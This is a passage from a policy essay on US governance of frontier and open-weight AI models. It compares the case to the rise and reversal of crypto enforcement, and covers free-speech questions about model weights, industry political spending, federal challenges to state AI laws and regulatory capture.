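That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the best models overall. With a gap that short, controls on a hosted model might keep a dangerous ability from the public for less than a year.

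### Chinese models and the American framework

Several of the most capable open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, come from China. American regulators have no authority over their developers.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* confirms that the Trump administration's review framework of August 2026 leaves out open models, and reports that nothing in its text restricts them after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that a voluntary cooperation scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. That is fair, since a Chinese company has little to gain from Washington's goodwill, but it does not explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight models. Their developers could cooperate before release, while a test could still change the outcome.

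Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears domination by a few closed American developers more than it fears Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, warned that the exemption could give Chinese companies a "boost".

According to Axios, the administration has considered other tools for Chinese models. One was an order letting American companies host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered putting the developers on its Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence, and security officials considered an advisory to discourage use. None of this was settled in August 2026.

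### Which users would each measure reach?

| Measure | Who would feel it | Who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before a domestic developer publishes weights | Everyone who might have downloaded the model | Users of foreign models |
| Orders to websites that distribute weights | Casual users and most companies | Anyone who already has a copy or finds another source |
| Liability for cloud firms that run the model | Their customers, including anyone running it at large scale | People with their own hardware |
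| A registry of models that businesses may deploy | Companies with assets and a reputation to lose | Individuals, criminals and users abroad |
| A ban on government use | Agencies and perhaps their suppliers | Everyone else |

Orders to websites have a poor record. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but other copies kept circulating. A Chinese developer can also publish on Chinese sites, which an American order would not affect.

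Rules for businesses would be more effective against a narrower problem. Officials worry that a Chinese model might write insecure code or give slanted answers, which would mostly harm the companies that use it and their customers. Thomas's registry would suit this problem well, because a bank that could lose its licence will obey a rule against using unregistered models.

Regulators could also target companies that retrain models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company generally takes on a developer's duties if its retraining uses more than a third of the original compute. This threshold covers serious competitors but misses people who strip out safeguards, which takes very little compute. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed in 2023 that they could undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

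The only protection that stays with every copy is one the developer builds in before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data so that it never learned the material. The model then resisted long attempts to teach it the subject, and its general abilities hardly suffered. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, and the researchers tested only fairly small models. A government could require domestic developers to filter training data in a similar way, and could publish the method in the hope that foreign developers would copy it.

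### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

Any American rule against publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to put it on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that its source code was speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code was speech.

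The government can still restrict some code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but held that the government could regulate what it did when someone ran it, as long as the rule did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

Weights are a harder case than source code. A programmer can learn an idea by reading Bernstein's program, but nobody can read 700 billion numbers, so publishing weights looks more like handing out a working machine. But researchers do learn from weights by experimenting on them, and a ban on publication would stop that work too. A court that followed *Corley* would probably allow a restriction backed by good evidence that a particular model was dangerous, and would be more sceptical of one that covered every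 model above a certain size. No court has ruled on this question yet. The Tornado Cash users also made a free-speech claim, but they lost it in the trial court and did not appeal it.

A rule about which models a business may deploy is safer because it restricts what the company does with a model and leaves everyone free to publish and study it.

Restrictions on Chinese models could also conflict with Americans' right to receive foreign ideas, which they have in addition to the right to publish their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. But in January 2025 the Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned, mainly because the app collected data on 170 million Americans. That reasoning could support a ban on a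 Chinese chatbot that runs on servers in China, but it would not apply well to downloaded weights, which can run on a computer with no internet connection and send nothing back.

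## Why was crypto enforcement reversed, and could AI rules go the same way?

The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025 after losing in court. That year, US agencies also dropped crypto cases they had not lost, including the SEC's case against Coinbase, which was going fairly well for the SEC.

### The 2024 election

Crypto companies prepared for the 2024 elections by funding Fairshake, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. Most of Fairshake's money came from Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) puts the industry's spending on that year's congressional races at $133 million. About $40 million of it went towards defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. After Brown lost,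 Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

Brown lost by less than four points in a state Donald Trump won by eleven, so he might have lost even without Fairshake's ads. But other members of Congress could not be sure of that, and few wanted to be the next target. In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators voted for the stablecoin bill the industry wanted.

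Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, so its spending does not directly explain what happened at the SEC. Trump had once said that bitcoin seemed like a scam, but in July 2024 he promised a bitcoin conference that he would fire Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair, on his first day in office. That September his family helped launch a crypto company, World Liberty Financial. Trump may have believed that the SEC had overreached, wanted the industry's support, or seen a business opportunity, and the public record does not show how much each motive mattered.

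### What the new administration dropped

Gensler left on 20 January 2025. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase on 27 February and its case against Binance on 29 May. It dismissed both "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again. A future chair who disagrees could sue the two exchanges only over what they do later.

In April Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche closed the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, a Justice Department unit set up in 2021. He told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges and mixers for their users' crimes or for unwitting breaches of regulations, and to focus on people who defraud investors or use crypto for crimes such as terrorism. Prosecutors still took Roman Storm of Tornado Cash to trial that summer.

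In March, Trump pardoned the exchange BitMEX and its founders. In October he pardoned Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder. The White House said that the Biden administration had prosecuted Zhao without alleging fraud or identifying a victim. Zhao's pardon is harder to defend than dropping the Coinbase case. Judges disagreed about whether tokens traded on exchanges were securities, but nobody seriously doubted that Binance needed a working anti-money-laundering programme, and Zhao had admitted that it lacked one. The pardon also looked bad because an Abu Dhabi fund had used World Liberty Financial's stablecoin that year to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

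### What survived

In mid-2025 the SEC and Ripple jointly asked Judge Analisa Torres to cut Ripple's penalty from $125 million to $50 million and to lift her order against future violations. She refused because the two sides could not cancel a court's final judgment by agreement alone. The SEC could drop pending cases, but it needed the court's approval to undo a judgment it had already won.

Fraud prosecutions continued too, including those of Alex Mashinsky of Celsius and Do Kwon of Terra. Zhao's pardon did not cancel Binance's own guilty plea or remove its monitors.

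New York's BitLicense and the EU's MiCA never depended on who ran the SEC. Some states also acted where federal agencies had withdrawn. In April 2025, Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase under state securities law, arguing that states had to fill the gap.

### A failed bill and a proposed rule

Crypto companies had benefited from a change of officials, and they knew that the next change could hurt them. NPR points out that the rules for crypto can depend on who controls the White House. The Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages, would have made the rules more permanent by putting them in a statute. It would have divided oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, a much smaller agency, and given the CFTC most of the work. Critics saw this as a way for the industry to avoid close scrutiny, which the industry denied.

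On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the bill, which needed 60 votes. CBS News reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it. One of the four, Thom Tillis, switched his vote for procedural reasons, according to Davis-Diver, and the other three were worried about lending by community banks. The industry had threatened to do to other senators what it did to Brown, but this time it did not win over any Democrats.

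The CLARITY Act expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) thinks a Democratic rewrite is more likely than last-minute passage.

The SEC has meanwhile proposed its own rule. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes Regulation Crypto Assets, published on 18 August, as the agency's first proposal designed specifically for token sales. It would apply when a company sells a token that is not itself a security while promising work that should make the buyer a profit. Without registering the sale, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years, and a larger project could raise up to $75 million every 12 months. The DAO's 2016 sale raised about $150 million, twice the limit for larger projects.

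The proposal also includes a conditional safe harbour, under which some token sales would not count as investment contracts. A sale that uses one of the exemptions is still a sale of a security, so the SEC can sue the seller for fraud. If a sale qualified for the safe harbour, the SEC would probably lose that power, though prosecutors could still use ordinary fraud law. The rule would also override some state securities laws.

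On 24 November Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it would weaken investor protections and favour crypto companies over others that raise money (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*).

### Correction or retreat?

Supporters of the new policy say it corrects an abuse. The SEC had sued exchanges for failing to register when they had almost no workable way to do so, and it now puts its expectations in a proposed rule that anyone can comment on. WilmerHale's lawyers, who advise companies on such sales, welcome the greater clarity. The SEC's remaining crypto cases concern fraud, which hurt most of the people who lost money in 2022.

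Opponents reply that registration exists to prevent fraud, because a company that must publish its accounts can't lie about them as easily. They argue that an agency that waits for fraud will usually act after the money is gone, as happened with FTX. Davis-Diver describes the Clarity Act as special treatment that would let the industry avoid securities law.

The supporters are right about much of what the SEC dropped, but less so about what has replaced it. Regulation Crypto Assets covers companies that sell new tokens, but not exchanges and other intermediaries. FTX was an exchange, and no federal statute written for crypto exchanges yet requires them to keep customers' tokens separate. The Clarity Act was meant to provide rules for exchanges. Until Congress passes something like it, customers must rely on state licences and the terms of their contracts.

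### Who can undo what

| Kind of measure | What it takes to undo it | In crypto | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit or order against one company | A decision by the agency | The SEC's case against Coinbase, dropped in 2025 | The order against Anthropic's models, lifted after 18 days |
| Executive order | The president's signature | Biden's 2022 order on crypto, revoked in January 2025 | Biden's 2023 order on AI, revoked in January 2025 |
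| Agency rule | A new rule with written reasons, usually after public comment | Regulation Crypto Assets, if the SEC adopts it | The AI Diffusion Rule, repealed in November 2026 |
| Statute | A vote of the legislature | The GENIUS Act | California's SB 53 |

Rules last longer than orders partly because courts check the reasons for repealing them. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration had not properly explained why it was scrapping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. But an agency can leave a rule in place without enforcing it, as the Trump administration did with the AI Diffusion Rule for 18 months.

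Statutes have the same weakness if only one agency can enforce them. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, yet the number of new SEC crypto cases fell by more than half. A statute is harder to ignore if state officials or injured people can also enforce it in court.

Most federal policy on frontier models depends on measures that the president or another official can undo alone. A president could, for example, end the pre-release review of new models in an afternoon, or make it much harsher by threatening export controls. State laws on frontier AI are more durable, so developers who dislike them need a court or Congress to remove them.

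### The "Chokepoint State"

Discretion can also let officials favor one company over another. Just Security's June 2026 essay *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the second Trump administration does this systematically. It applies Farrell and Newman's idea of the chokepoint to domestic government. In its account, officials look for something that companies or universities cannot do without, such as federal grants, visas or permission to export, and use their control over it to reward allies, punish opponents and set rules that Congress never passed.

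According to the essay, the June order on AI fits this pattern even though it is voluntary. The order has no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model, and the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen. Large developers may like this arrangement as much as officials do, because a company with good access to the White House can gain more from favours than from a rule that applies equally to everyone.

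The government's treatment of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could be another example. The civil rights group NAACP and others sued xAI over gas turbines that power its data centre in Mississippi, saying it had no permit for them. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) notes that Musk gave more to Trump's campaign than any other donor. That same month, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court, to withdraw its two best models.

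The contrast hints at favouritism, but the two cases concern different laws and risks. The Justice Department gave reasons for its request, including that the data centre matters to the military and that Mississippi had decided no permit was necessary. Comparing similar cases would give better evidence. For example, favouritism would be less likely if the department also defended the data centres of companies that criticise the president.

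Defenders of executive discretion have a serious argument. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that legislatures and courts are too slow and too poorly informed to manage emergencies, and that elections and public opinion restrain presidents better than statutes do. An agency also cannot pursue every breach of the law, which is why the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should usually not review a decision to leave a case alone. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, made a similar point about xAI, saying that enforcing federal law was ultimately the job of the executive, "not private interest groups".

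These arguments work best when a danger is new and urgent. They explain why an official might need to stop a model at short notice, but not why the standard should still be secret months later. Voters also cannot punish favouritism they never hear about. Both parties have this problem, since Biden's bank supervisors used letters and private conversations to discourage banks from serving crypto companies.

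### Political money on both sides of AI

AI companies and investors copied Fairshake. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI investors (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm also funded Fairshake, each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

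A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money was not spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. They spent a combined total of more than $20 million on his Democratic primary in June 2026, with Public First supporting him and Leading the Future opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lawmakers might conclude that writing an AI law is politically dangerous, or that defeating someone who wrote one does not make the issue go away.

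The November midterms went badly for both the crypto and AI industries. White counts $170 million of crypto spending. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats, and their largest bet on a competitive general election also lost. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day.

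AI rules would therefore be harder to reverse quietly than crypto enforcement was. Most voters had no strong opinion about token exchanges in 2024, so a politician could help the industry at little political risk. Many voters now dislike data centres or fear for their jobs. The crypto industry also mostly took the same position, whereas AI developers and their executives are funding both sides of the argument. But voters who are angry about electricity bills may not notice if Congress weakens a rule about reporting safety incidents.

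### Washington against the states

Since state laws are the most durable American rules for frontier developers, the Trump administration has tried to remove or weaken them. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a White House executive order of 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had passed them. The order's main argument is that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups.

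A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. One of its main arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though most of the farms were outside California. The other main argument is that federal law already overrides the state laws. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026, but the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

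Pressure can change AI rules without a court victory. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, for example in hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, because Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law from the start. The FTC's proposal still used the original law as its example after the state had repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

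Only Congress can clearly override state AI laws, and so far it has refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ban on enforcing those laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

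Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one.

Suppose the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident. If it were a ceiling, New York could not keep its 72-hour deadline. If it were a floor, New York could keep it, but the federal deadline would replace California's ordinary 15-day one. Other comparisons would be harder, because a state might set a shorter deadline but cover fewer kinds of incident, and someone would have to decide which law was more protective.

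In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though it could pass a federal standard and supervise the industry more closely. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The executive branch may therefore keep its discretion over much of federal AI policy until at least January 2029.

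### When a company asks for regulation

Ryan VanGrack, a Coinbase executive, said before the Clarity vote that whether people love or hate crypto, they "should want it regulated". AI developers have also called for regulation. An OpenAI executive said in June 2026 that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced models, and Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to block risky training.

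Crypto's history is a reason for caution about companies that ask to be regulated. Sam Bankman-Fried spent much of 2022 lobbying for a bill that would have put exchanges like FTX under the CFTC, while he was misusing customers' deposits. Days after FTX failed, he agreed with a Vox reporter that his support for regulation had been mostly public relations. Coinbase was more sincere, since it had formally petitioned the SEC for rules, but it wanted particular ones. In January 2026 it withdrew its support for a Senate draft of the Clarity Act, partly because the draft limited the rewards that customers could earn on stablecoins.

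A company can want a rule for both good and selfish reasons. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. Both motives may exist within one AI developer, where safety researchers may fear a disaster while lawyers notice that a smaller rival could not afford the same tests.

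Outsiders can look for evidence of a company's motives in how it responds to regulation that would burden it. OpenAI's record is mixed. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. These shifts could reflect honest changes of mind about what would work, but they also followed the political mood. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in 2025 is weak evidence of real concern, because the company already published the kind of safety framework the law requires. Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one would be a better test because it would slow Anthropic's own research, though it would hurt Anthropic less if every rival had to wait too.

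An internal email praising a licensing rule because it would keep out open-weight competitors would be strong evidence of capture, and a congressional committee could ask for such records. The details of the rules a company lobbies for are easier to check, including who would write the tests and whether small developers would get help with the costs.

The FRONTIER Act may provide another test. A developer can reasonably want one national rulebook, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) presents as the industry's main demand. But a developer that supports Trahan's federal floor accepts that states may later impose stricter rules. A developer that will accept federal duties only if they replace stricter state ones is at least partly asking for less regulation.
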